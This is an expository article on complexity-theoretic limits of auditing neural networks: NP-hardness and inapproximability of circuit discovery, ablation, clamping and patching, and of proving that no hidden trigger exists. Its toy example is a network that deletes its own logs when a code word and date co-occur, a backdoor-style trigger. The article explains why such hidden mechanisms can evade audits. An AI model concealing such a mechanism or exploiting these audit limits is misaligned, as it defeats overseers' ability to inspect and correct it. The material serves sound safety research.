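# Complexity-theoretic limits on auditing neural networks for hazardous internal mechanisms

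## What an audit asks, and how its difficulty is measured

An audit of a neural network for hazardous internal mechanisms searches the network's inner parts, rather than testing its outputs, for something that produces behaviour the auditor considers dangerous. The auditor may want to know which neurons produce a known behaviour, whether some rare input triggers a behaviour nobody has seen, or whether removing part of the network would remove the danger. An auditor who has the network's weights has all the information about it, and can run it on any input and switch off any neuron. But the auditor may not have enough time, because the number of possible inputs and the number of combinations of neurons both grow exponentially with the size of the network.

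Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Under assumptions most computer scientists accept, many natural audit questions about a network have no algorithm that is fast on every network, but some weaker questions do. A small change in a question's wording can affect whether such an algorithm exists, so the wording has to be exact.

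### Origins in neuroscience and in explainable AI

The questions were first asked about animals. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, considered an experimenter who can silence any set of neurons in a living animal and see whether a trained behaviour survives. Ramaswamy posed six questions a neuroscientist would want answered, including which is the smallest set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent. Each of the six is as hard as problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Most animals of interest also have more neurons than seconds in their lives, so an experimenter who ran one test per second could not complete even one test per neuron before the animal died.

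In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues applied the same theory to artificial networks, but their questions were about inputs, such as which features of an input are enough to determine the model's output and how few would have to change to reverse it. They counted one class of models as more interpretable than another if such questions were easier to answer for it. By that measure, decision trees were more interpretable than multi-layer networks on every question they compared.

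Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham then turned from a network's input to its internal parts in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024). They proved that finding a small working part of a network is hard, even though the network, unlike a brain, can be fully observed and altered. The result challenges a hope common among cognitive scientists that this access would make artificial networks easy to take apart. Their *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) extended the analysis to a wide range of questions about a network's parts.

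### The network, the circuit and the hazard

The network in these results is the multi-layer perceptron, a stack of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products together with a constant (its bias), and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). In matrix form, layer i computes

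hᵢ = relu(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ), with h₀ = x,

where x is the input, Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ the biases. The last layer uses a step function instead, which gives 1 if its sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The network M therefore turns each input x into a yes or no, M(x), and its size is its number of neurons.

A multi-layer perceptron is simpler than a modern language model. But the transformer architecture behind language models contains multi-layer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues consider their results relevant to neuron-level audits of transformers too.

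A toy network with six neurons shows the definitions at work. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1. Let x₁ be 1 when a request contains a certain code word, x₂ when the request arrives on a certain date, and x₃ when an administrator has signed it. An output of 1 means that the system deletes its own logs. Between inputs and output sit two hidden neurons:

- A = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- B = relu(x₃)
- output = step(A + B − 1)

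Neuron A is active only when the code word and the date occur together, and neuron B copies the administrator's signature. Either neuron is enough to delete the logs.

A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons with the connections among them. To run a circuit alone, the auditor deletes every neuron outside it and leaves the remaining weights and biases unchanged. The input and output neurons always stay in so that outputs can be compared. A circuit is sufficient if, run alone, it gives the same output as the whole network on the inputs considered. On the request (1, 1, 1), where all three conditions hold, the toy network outputs 1. It still outputs 1 if either A or B is deleted, because the other alone brings the sum to exactly zero. With both deleted, the sum is −1 and the output flips to 0.

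A hazardous mechanism is a part of a network that produces a behaviour an auditor has specified as dangerous, such as deleting logs. The theory assumes that the auditor has already made this judgement and has some way of recognising the behaviour in the output. Deciding what to count as dangerous may be harder in practice than the problem the theory addresses.

### Turning an audit into a computational problem

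An audit question is a precisely stated computational problem whose input is a network and whose answer is a circuit, a yes or no, or a count. Adolfi and colleagues generate theirs by filling in the blanks of a single template. The basic template reads: given a network M, return a circuit C with a certain property and at most u neurons, such that C(x) = M(x) over a certain range of inputs, or report that none exists.

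The property is what the auditor requires of the circuit. The simplest property is sufficiency. In ablation, the auditor instead looks for neurons whose removal, or setting to zero, changes the output of the rest of the network. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and setting a neuron to zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Patching avoids this by replacing activations with values from another run of the network.

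Coverage is the range of inputs over which a claim must hold, either given inputs for a local claim or every possible input for a global one. In the toy network, the circuit without B is sufficient on (1, 1, 1) but not globally, because on (0, 0, 1) the full network deletes the logs and the circuit does not. An auditor who tested only the local claim would miss that (0, 0, 1) also triggers the deletion.

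Without the size bound u, the question would be trivial, because the whole network is always a sufficient circuit for itself. An auditor can also require a small circuit in two other ways. A sufficient circuit is minimum if no sufficient circuit is smaller, and minimal if no proper part of it is sufficient. A minimal circuit need not be minimum. If a behaviour can run either through one neuron or through a pair that works only together, the pair is minimal, because neither of its neurons suffices alone. It is not minimum, because the single neuron is a smaller sufficient circuit.

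The last part of the template is the form of the answer. The auditor may want to find a circuit, decide whether one exists, or count how many there are. The table shows some ways to fill in the template for the toy network, with the input and output neurons always kept.

| Property | Coverage | Size bound | Form | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Local, on (1, 1, 1) | At most 5 neurons | Decide | Yes |
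| Sufficient | Local, on (1, 1, 1) | At most 5 neurons | Find | Drop A, or drop B |
| Sufficient | Local, on (1, 1, 1) | None | Count | 3 |
| Sufficient | Global | At most 5 neurons | Decide | No |
| Ablation of hidden neurons changes the output | Local, on (1, 1, 1) | At most 1 neuron | Decide | No |
| Ablation of hidden neurons changes the output | Local, on (1, 1, 1) | At most 2 neurons | Decide | Yes |

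Most hardness proofs address the yes-or-no question of whether a circuit exists, though this form seems the least useful to an auditor. They do so because, as Adolfi and colleagues explained in 2024, a method for finding a circuit also determines whether one exists, so finding is at least as hard as deciding. Counting circuits is also at least as hard, since the count shows whether there are any.

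### The classes of difficulty

An auditor can check whether a proposed circuit reproduces a network's output on one given input by running both and comparing the results. This takes about twice as much work if there are twice as many connections. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than nᶜ, where n is the size of the input and c is a fixed number. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. Theorists use P as the boundary of what is tractable. This boundary is generous, because it allows algorithms that need n¹⁰ steps, which would be too slow to use on any real network.

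Without the colleague, the auditor must decide whether any circuit of at most u neurons reproduces the output on this input. Finding such a circuit may be laborious, but the auditor can check a proposed one with the two runs just described. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly, as here. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The small-circuit problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it on all networks unless P = NP.

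A claim like "at least as hard as every problem in NP" sounds impossible to establish, since there are infinitely many such problems. The tool that makes it possible is the reduction, a quick recipe for converting any instance of one problem into an instance of another so that the answers match. The search for a hidden trigger gives a clean example. The question is whether any input at all makes a given network output 1. The known hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula, can some choice of true and false for its variables make it true? Take the formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)". With 1 for true and 0 for false, relu(1 − p) computes "not p" and relu(p + q − 1) computes "p and q". An "or" needs no new device, because "p or q" is the same as "not (not p and not q)". The formula becomes a network:

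- c₁ = relu(1 − relu(relu(1 − p) + relu(1 − q) − 1))
- c₂ = relu(1 − relu(p + q − 1))
- output = step(c₁ + c₂ − 2)

The rest of the network is a few neurons that copy a value from one layer to the next. The output is 1 exactly when both halves of the formula are true, for instance at p = 1 and q = 0. Barceló and colleagues proved that a construction like this works for every Boolean circuit and takes only polynomial time. A fast algorithm that finds triggers in any network could therefore be used to solve SAT quickly, and through SAT every other problem in NP. To show that an audit question is hard, one converts a known hard problem into the audit question, not the reverse.

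Some questions have short evidence for "no" instead. One is whether a network's output on a given input stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons in a set H the auditor ablates. An auditor might ask this to see whether a safeguard survives damage or how hard a hazard is to disable. A single set of at most k neurons whose ablation changes the output proves the answer is no, while proving a yes requires ruling out every such set. Problems whose no-answers have short, quickly checkable evidence form the class co-NP. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this robustness question is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is in the class and as hard as any problem in it.

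The global version of the small-circuit question is harder still. Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that agrees with the network on every possible input? A proposed circuit is no longer enough to confirm a yes answer, because it must match the network on every input, and 300 binary inputs give 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The question has the form "there is a circuit such that for all inputs a quickly checkable condition holds", and problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues describe the class as an NP search with a helper that answers any NP question in a single step. The global small-circuit question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, so even a perfect SAT solver would probably not make it tractable.

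The class #P covers counting how many solutions an NP problem has, and counting the sufficient circuits for a given input is #P-complete. The count is useful to an auditor because a rough search has a good chance of finding a sufficient circuit if there are many of them.

All these classes measure difficulty against the total size of the input, which can overstate the difficulty when one part of the problem stays small. In the robustness question, suppose H contains only 20 neurons, however large the network around them. The auditor can try every subset of H, which takes at most 2²⁰, or about a million, runs of the network. The number of runs is exponential in the size of H alone, and a bigger network only makes each run longer. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where k is the small quantity, called the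 parameter.

Some small quantities don't help in this way. Suppose the auditor wants a sufficient circuit of only ten neurons in a network of 1,000. The obvious method is to try all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. For a circuit of k neurons in a network of n, the number of sets grows roughly as nᵏ, so the running time grows rapidly with the network even if k stays at ten. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is W[1]-hard with circuit size as the parameter, which means it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT and W[1] are equal. Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with two NP-complete problems on graphs. Vertex cover asks for k points such that every edge touches at least one of them, and it can be solved in time about 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. Clique asks for k points that are all joined to one another, and hardly anyone expects an algorithm of that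 kind for it.

### A large search space is not a proof

A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one, but this does not prove that finding the right one is infeasible. Some problems with huge search spaces can be solved quickly. One is the minimum spanning tree problem, such as finding the cheapest set of cables that connects 20 towns. If a cable can join any two towns, there are 20¹⁸ ways to connect them all without a redundant cable, around 2.6 × 10²³. A simple rule finds the cheapest way by going through the 190 possible cables in order of price, lowest first, and buying each one unless its two ends are already connected. The rule never reconsiders a purchase, so it leaves almost the entire space unexamined.

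Ramaswamy argued, in the case of brains, that a question can be tractable even when the number of possible answers explodes combinatorially. A hardness proof gives evidence that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a question. Some audit questions do have efficient algorithms. For example, a quasi-minimal circuit can be found in polynomial time, even though there are exponentially many candidates. This is a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks that behaviour.

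### Why "none exists" is harder to prove than "one exists"

An auditor who finds a trigger can write it down, and anyone with a copy of the network can feed it in and confirm that the logs disappear. They can check a small circuit that produces a hazardous output on a known input in the same way. Finding such a trigger or circuit may take years or luck, but the evidence is short, and a sceptic who had no part in the search can verify it.

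A finding that no such input or circuit exists can't be demonstrated with a single example. "No input triggers this behaviour" covers every input, and "no circuit of at most 50 neurons produces it" covers every circuit of that size. Because the "exists" versions of these questions are NP-complete, the "none exists" versions are co-NP-complete. If every true "none exists" claim had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP would equal co-NP, which few theorists believe. Assuming NP ≠ co-NP is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make the two classes equal, but they might be equal even if P ≠ NP.

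The assumption rules out only a method that gives a short proof for every safe network, so some safe networks can still have short proofs. For example, if the output neuron has a negative bias and no positive incoming weights, its sum can never reach zero, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Checking the last layer is then enough to prove that no trigger exists. A search that finds no trigger proves that none exists only if the search was exhaustive.

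Global claims also complicate the easier side of the asymmetry. An auditor can exhibit a circuit, but the claim that it matches the network on every input has no short evidence in general.

### What the results assume

These hardness results depend on two unproved assumptions, P ≠ NP for the classical classes and FPT ≠ W[1] for the parameterised ones. Such assumptions are hard to avoid, because an unconditional proof that the small-circuit question has no polynomial-time algorithm would itself prove P ≠ NP. The results are also worst-case, so they imply that every fast method fails on some networks, but not how common those networks are.

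Recent results are a reason to examine the assumptions closely. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hardness hypotheses with an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude. It cut the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM (deciding whether three of n numbers sum to zero) and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths in a graph. This has no bearing on P ≠ NP, because both problems were already in P and the hypotheses concerned only how small the exponent could get. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler algorithm for 3SUM and extended the improvement to sums of k numbers for every odd k from five up, again in polynomial time.

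A third refutation, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), comes closer. ETH held that 3SAT, the version of SAT with three terms per clause, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October OpenAI produced an algorithm whose exponent is of order n log log n / √(log n). That is less than cn for large n, so the hypothesis is false, but the running time still outgrows every polynomial. Two years earlier, Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, had explained why he thought P ≠ NP was better supported than the three hypotheses now refuted (*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, 2026). A fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, he argued, and no theorem of comparable reach supported the other hypotheses. P versus NP was still open at the end of November (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*,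 2026), although on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a paper presenting an AI model's proof of its algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture. Anthropic's paper included a formal verification by the same model.

The failure of ETH affects audits in two ways. First, Ramaswamy wrote that answering the six questions takes exponentially many experiments unless P = NP, but P ≠ NP rules out only a polynomial number. The exponential claim would have needed an assumption like ETH. Second, one of the better reasons to believe that FPT ≠ W[1] was that ETH implied it. The two classes may still differ, but W[1]-hardness is now weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness is.

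## Finding a small circuit that produces a behaviour

Suppose a network produced a dangerous output, such as a command to delete its logs, on one recorded input. An auditor trying to find the neurons responsible will look for a small set, because someone has to study them. This is the small-circuit problem, which Adolfi and colleagues call the bounded local sufficient circuit problem. Given a network M, an input x and a budget u, the task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x).

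Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by reducing the clique problem to it. The clique problem asks whether a graph contains a clique, a set of k points (vertices) with an edge between every pair. They convert the graph into a network whose small circuits correspond exactly to the graph's cliques.

### From a graph to a network

The network has four layers.

- The input layer has one neuron, which receives the value 1.
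- The vertex layer has one neuron for each vertex, with bias 0. The input neuron feeds each of them with weight 1, so each outputs 1.
- The edge layer has one neuron for each edge, with bias −1. The neurons for the edge's two ends feed it with weight 1. It outputs relu(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if both are present and relu(1 − 1) = 0 if only one is.
- The output layer has one neuron, which adds up the edge neurons and has bias −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1).

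A clique of k vertices has k(k − 1)/2 edges, and the output neuron's sum is positive only if at least that many edge neurons are active. (Here the output is 1 only for a sum above zero. If a sum of exactly zero also gives 1, the bias has to be one lower.) The budget is u = k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which covers the clique's edge neurons, its vertex neurons, and the input and output. A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges can't contain the clique, so the conversion can rule out such graphs without building a network.

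In an example graph with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4, edges 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3 form a triangle and a fourth edge joins 3 to 4. With k = 3, the question is whether the graph contains a triangle. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons, the output bias is −2 and the budget is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In the full network all four edge neurons output 1, so their sum plus the bias is 4 − 2 = 2 and the network outputs 1. A sufficient circuit must also output 1, so it needs at least three active edge neurons, each of which needs the vertex neurons for both its endpoints.

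| Edge neurons in the circuit | Vertex neurons they need | Total, with input and output |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 |
| 1-2, 1-3, 3-4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| 1-2, 2-3, 3-4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| 1-3, 2-3, 3-4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| All four | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |

Only the triangle's circuit fits the budget. Any choice that includes 3-4 has to pay for vertex neuron 4, which no other edge uses.

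The same count proves the general case. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, its neurons form a sufficient circuit of exactly u neurons. Conversely, any sufficient circuit contains at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons. These edges must touch at least k vertices, because j vertices have at most j(j − 1)/2 edges among them. A circuit within the budget therefore has exactly k vertex neurons and k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, so an edge must join every pair of those vertices. The network has one neuron per vertex, one per edge and two more, so building it takes polynomial time. A fast algorithm for finding small circuits would therefore find cliques quickly, and since every problem in NP reduces to finding cliques, it would solve those problems quickly too.

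### Why deleting one neuron at a time can fail

The problem is hard because edge neurons share vertex neurons. Keeping an edge neuron adds only that neuron to the circuit if both of its vertex neurons are already there, but otherwise it also adds the missing vertex neurons. How much a neuron adds to the circuit's size therefore depends on which others stay.

An auditor who goes through the neurons one by one, deleting each one whose removal leaves the output unchanged, may not find the smallest circuit. In the four-vertex example, the result depends on the order. If the auditor tries edge neuron 3-4 first, the deletion succeeds, vertex neuron 4 becomes useless, and the triangle remains. If the auditor tries edge neuron 1-2 first, that deletion also succeeds, because three active edge neurons are left, but then nothing else can be deleted. The remaining nine-neuron circuit is minimal, since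 every neuron in it matters, but it is not minimum, since the triangle circuit is smaller.

Adolfi and colleagues note that a leading automated method for finding circuits works in roughly this way, removing components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. Newer methods are faster and work differently. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which is usable on language models because the computation it needs grows with about the square of the number of model locations it considers. Like any polynomial-time method, though, it must fail to find the smallest circuit in some networks unless P = NP.

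### Shallow networks are no easier

The network in the proof has only two hidden layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and every connection has weight 1. The problem is therefore NP-hard even for shallow networks with few inputs and small weights. This is somewhat surprising, because people often blame depth for making neural networks hard to understand.

The hardness also barely depends on the input. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the network ignores its input if the input connections have a weight of 0 and biases supply the 1s. The proof still works, for continuous inputs as well as binary ones. The hard part is still choosing among exponentially many subsets of neurons.

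In the construction, the output bias and the circuit size grow with k but not with the rest of the graph. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterized by circuit size, and remains so when the bias is also a parameter. The network's width can grow with the graph. An auditor can make the problem feasible by limiting both depth and width, but only because this limits the size of the whole network.

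### Settling for a nearly smallest circuit

Few auditors need the smallest circuit. If the smallest has 780 neurons, one with 800 would probably be just as useful. But several natural relaxations of the problem are still hard.

One relaxation allows an additive error, so the algorithm may return a circuit with up to c more neurons than the smallest, where c is the same for every network. Adolfi and colleagues report that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this, and a variation on the triangle example shows why. Let c be 5. Replace each vertex neuron with six copies, and give each edge neuron a bias of −11, so that it is active only if all twelve copies at its two ends are present. The triangle's circuit now has 18 + 3 + 2 = 23 neurons. A sufficient circuit that doesn't contain the triangle needs copies for all four vertices, so it has at least 24 + 3 + 2 = 29 neurons. An algorithm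 guaranteed to stay within five neurons of the smallest circuit can return at most 28, so it has to find the triangle. With c + 1 copies, the same construction works for any c and any graph, so an additive guarantee would be as good as an exact one.

An additive error limit of five neurons is strict for a large circuit, so a percentage margin seems fairer. A polynomial-time approximation scheme provides an algorithm for each margin, such as 10% or 1%, that finds a circuit whose size is within that margin of the smallest. Each algorithm must run in polynomial time, though the time may rise steeply as the margin shrinks. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists unless P = NP. Their proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest vertices that touch every edge, because it is a minimisation problem, like the circuit problem, while clique is a maximisation problem.

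Their network has one neuron for each vertex and two for each edge. If the graph has |E| edges and its smallest cover has s vertices, the smallest sufficient circuit has 2|E| + s + 2 neurons. If no vertex touches more than B edges, the cover needs at least |E|/B vertices, so it makes up at least a fixed share of the circuit. The relative error therefore grows by a factor of at most 6B when the auditor reads off the cover from the circuit. With B = 3, a circuit within 1% of the smallest gives a cover within 18% of the smallest. An auditor who could get within any chosen margin of the smallest circuit in polynomial time could also get arbitrarily close to the smallest cover in polynomial time, which earlier work had shown to be impossible unless P = NP.

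Unlike the clique proof, this proof must count only circuits whose neurons connect from input to output. Some neurons in the construction are NOT gates, which output 1 even when they receive no input. If disconnected circuits counted, an auditor could delete all the vertex neurons without changing the output.

Even without an approximation scheme, an algorithm could still guarantee a circuit within a constant factor of the smallest, for instance at most twice as large. Vertex cover has no approximation scheme, but a simple method gets within a factor of two by repeatedly picking an edge that the cover doesn't yet touch and adding both of its ends. Adolfi and colleagues rule out constant-factor approximation for ablation, clamping and patching, but do not prove this for sufficient circuits.

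For networks with several output neurons, which their definition allows, a reduction from the hitting set problem rules out polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor unless P = NP. The hitting set problem is to find the fewest elements such that each of m given sets contains at least one of them. The network has a single input neuron, one output neuron for each set, and a row of m + 1 hidden neurons for each element. A signal passes through a row only if all its neurons are present, and the last neuron feeds the outputs of all the sets that contain the element. In the full network every output is 1, so a sufficient circuit must contain complete rows for elements that hit every set. If the smallest hitting set has h elements, the smallest circuit has 1 + m + (m + 1)h = (m + 1)(h + 1) neurons. A sufficient circuit twice that size has room for at most 2(h + 1) complete rows, so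 it gives a hitting set of at most 4h elements. The same argument works for other constant factors, and no polynomial-time algorithm approximates hitting set within any constant factor unless P = NP. The argument also rules out an approximation scheme for such networks without the end-to-end condition. For networks with a single yes-or-no output, the theorems of Adolfi and colleagues leave constant factors open.

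A related problem is provably much harder to approximate. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which input variables, rather than which neurons, an auditor can remove from a system without changing any of its decisions. If the auditor receives the system as a compact circuit rather than a full table of its decisions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than Λ/log Λ, where Λ is the length of the description, unless P = NP. A factor that large guarantees almost nothing. Checking even a single deletion is co-NP-complete because the decisions must stay the same on every admissible input, whereas a local sufficient circuit can be checked with two runs.

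### Algorithms that are usually right

An auditor might also accept a method that sometimes fails. The method could finish in polynomial time on every network but give a wrong answer on a few. A randomized method could be right with high probability on every network, or it could always be right and finish in polynomial time with high probability.

Adolfi and colleagues state that none of these options is available for any of the problems they prove hard. Their only proof of this is a one-sentence sketch. It relies on several unnamed conjectures about complexity classes and on the reasoning in Wareham (2022), *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*, a paper about the automated design of cooperating agents.

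The claim is still plausible for randomised algorithms. Most theorists believe that random choices don't let polynomial-time algorithms solve any yes-or-no problems outside P. If they are right, a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give P = NP. For an algorithm that fails on a few networks, the claim depends on how many. The standard results exclude algorithms whose number of errors grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The number of different networks grows exponentially, so an algorithm that failed on 1% of them would make exponentially many errors. The results therefore don't exclude an algorithm with a 99% success rate, which would be very useful to an auditor.

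### Ablation, clamping and patching

A sufficient circuit shows which neurons are enough to produce a behaviour, but not how to stop it, because neurons outside the circuit may be able to produce it too. To stop it, the auditor has to intervene in the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues study three interventions, each limited to at most u neurons.

| Problem | Find at most u neurons such that | What an auditor would use it for | Local version | Global version |
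|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing them changes the output | Finding neurons that the behaviour depends on in the intact network | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamping | Fixing their activations at a given value changes the output | Finding neurons that can force a behaviour on or off | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | Giving them their activations from a run on input y makes the network output M(y) on other inputs | Finding neurons that control a behaviour in context, in order to steer or edit it | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |

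In the global versions, the same neurons must work on every possible input. No one has yet shown whether these versions are Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

The proof for ablation also uses cliques, in a network where some neurons suppress others. Each vertex has a regulator neuron, which one neuron excites with weight 1 and another suppresses with weight −2. While both are present, the regulator outputs 0, so the edge neurons and the output are also 0. Removing the suppressor lets the regulator activate. With the four-vertex graph and at most three removals, the auditor can change the output only by removing the suppressors of vertices 1, 2 and 3, which activates the neurons for all three edges of the triangle.

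Ablation switches a behaviour on in this example, a risk auditors should consider before removing neurons from a deployed system. The example is easy to change so that ablation switches the behaviour off instead, by feeding the result into four parallel NOT neurons, any one of which is enough to make the final output 1. Removing three of the four changes nothing, so the only way to switch the behaviour off within the budget is still to find the triangle.

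Choosing which neurons to clamp is hard even with a single hidden layer. The vertex neurons become the inputs, all set to 0, and the auditor has to find three that activate enough edge neurons when clamped to 1.

For patching, Adolfi and colleagues convert the dominating set problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex is next to a member of the set. In the four-vertex graph, vertex 3 is enough because it is next to all the others. The corresponding network has 17 neurons and outputs 0 when all its inputs are 1, and 1 when they are all 0. Each vertex has a hidden neuron that copies its input. If the auditor runs the network on all 1s but gives the hidden neuron for vertex 3 the value it had on all 0s, the output changes to 1. In general, finding a small set of neurons that changes the output this way is as hard as finding a small dominating set.

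All three problems are also hard to approximate within any constant factor. Adolfi and colleagues derive this from the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], but the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP is enough, because dominating set is about as hard to approximate as hitting set.

Running a circuit alone has the same effect as setting every other neuron to zero, so the objection that zero is an arbitrary value applies to sufficient circuits as well as to ablation. Adolfi and colleagues reply that removing neurons can be justified in some cases, and they also study clamping and patching for the other cases. Their results show that using a less arbitrary value doesn't make the search easier.

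Holding the rest of the network at its mean activations instead of at zero may not make the circuits found much more reliable. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in four image classifiers using both methods. They tested whether each circuit stayed close to the full network's output when the rest of the network took any of the values it could reach over a continuous region of inputs. On handwritten digits, 58% of the zero-based circuits and 56% of the mean-based ones passed. On a set of small photographs, the figures were 46% and 33%. The mean-based circuits did slightly better on the other two classifiers, but no more than 64% of them passed on either.

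Hadad and colleagues also ran a search in which every deletion had to pass a verifier, a program that proves or refutes a property over a whole region of inputs. All the resulting circuits passed and were about as small as the others. On the photographs, this search took 90 minutes per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search.

### Handing the search to a SAT solver

Any problem in NP can be translated into SAT in polynomial time, so an NP-complete problem can be given to SAT solvers, which programmers have spent decades making fast. These solvers need exponential time on some formulas, but they routinely handle industrial ones with millions of variables. Adolfi and colleagues suggest applying SAT-solving techniques to the local circuit problems, since researchers understand SAT solvers much better than interpretability heuristics.

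The translation is short for the triangle example. Each neuron gets a variable that is true if the neuron stays in the circuit. The clauses make an edge neuron active only if it and both of its vertex neurons stay, require at least three active edge neurons, and allow at most eight neurons in total. The solver returns the triangle. If the auditor lowers the limit to seven, the solver reports that no solution exists, which proves that the triangle's circuit is the smallest, something that deleting neurons one by one can't establish.

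Real networks have weights other than 1, so the formula must encode the arithmetic of every connection in binary. Its size is polynomial in the size of the network, but a model with billions of weights still requires billions of clauses.

Hadad and colleagues give the solver a smaller problem by looking for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, because a circuit missing the whole set would fail. The smallest sufficient circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets. This holds as long as adding components to a sufficient circuit never breaks it. That is true of the clique network, where no neuron suppresses another, but not of networks in general.

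In the four-vertex example, blocking sets of one or two neurons are enough:

- Removing the input neuron, the output neuron, or vertex neuron 1, 2 or 3 changes the output, so every sufficient circuit contains all five.
- Removing any two edge neurons changes the output, so a circuit can do without at most one of them.
- Removing vertex neuron 4 together with any edge neuron of the triangle changes the output, so a circuit without vertex neuron 4 needs all three edges of the triangle.

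The smallest set that meets these requirements is the triangle's circuit, which has eight neurons. Hitting set is also NP-complete, but solvers often handle it well. Hadad and colleagues used RC2, a solver for a version of SAT in which the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

The search for blocking sets stopped at sets of three components. An incomplete list still gives a lower bound on circuit size, because no sufficient circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that contains a component from every blocking set on the list. In some runs, the circuit found by deleting components one at a time was as small as this bound, which proved that it was a minimum. So although no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a nearly smallest circuit on every network, an auditor can sometimes prove that a particular circuit is the smallest, or calculate how much larger than the smallest it could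 be.

The method was also the slowest of those compared, and the classifiers were small, with circuits of at most a few dozen components. A network of 1,000 components has about 166 million sets of three to test, and one with a million has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

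## Claims that must hold for every input

A small circuit explains an output that the network has already produced, but safety claims usually concern outputs it has not produced yet. To know that a system will never delete its logs, an operator must rule this out for every possible request, including requests an attacker designs. Such claims are global, and they are even harder to settle when the auditor also has to search for a circuit or a trigger.

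### Reaching an unsafe output

The simplest global question, called reachability, is whether any permitted input gives an unsafe output. Linear inequalities define the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs, for example "every input lies between 0 and 1" and "the first output is larger than the second". The earlier reduction from SAT used inputs of 0 and 1, but verifiers usually have to handle inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. Both halves of the NP-completeness proof, membership in NP and NP-hardness, then need an extra idea.

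One half of the proof must show that a yes-answer has short evidence. This is not obvious for continuous inputs, because an unsafe input might take infinitely many decimals to write down. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) recounts the solution, which is to use an activation pattern as the evidence. The pattern has one bit per neuron, recording whether the neuron's sum is negative. This fixes whether each ReLU passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network becomes a linear function. Finding a permitted input that fits the pattern and gives an unsafe output is then a linear program, a system of linear inequalities solvable in polynomial time. The hard part is choosing the pattern, since n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ of them.

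The other half is a reduction from 3SAT, and here continuous inputs create a loophole. The formula "(p or q) and (p or not q) and (not p or q) and (not p or not q)" has no solution. Suppose the network uses 1 − p for "not p" and counts a clause as true if its terms add up to at least 1. Then p = q = ½ makes all four clauses true, because each adds up to ½ + ½. To close the loophole, the proof attaches a small device to every input x. One that works is

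relu(½ − relu(½ − x) − relu(x − ½)),

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between. The "unsafe" outputs are those where the formula comes out true and every device gives zero, so only genuine solutions count.

Reachability is therefore NP-complete, and certifying that no permitted input is unsafe is co-NP-complete. Several papers had claimed this from 2017 on, according to Alsmann and colleagues, before Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021.

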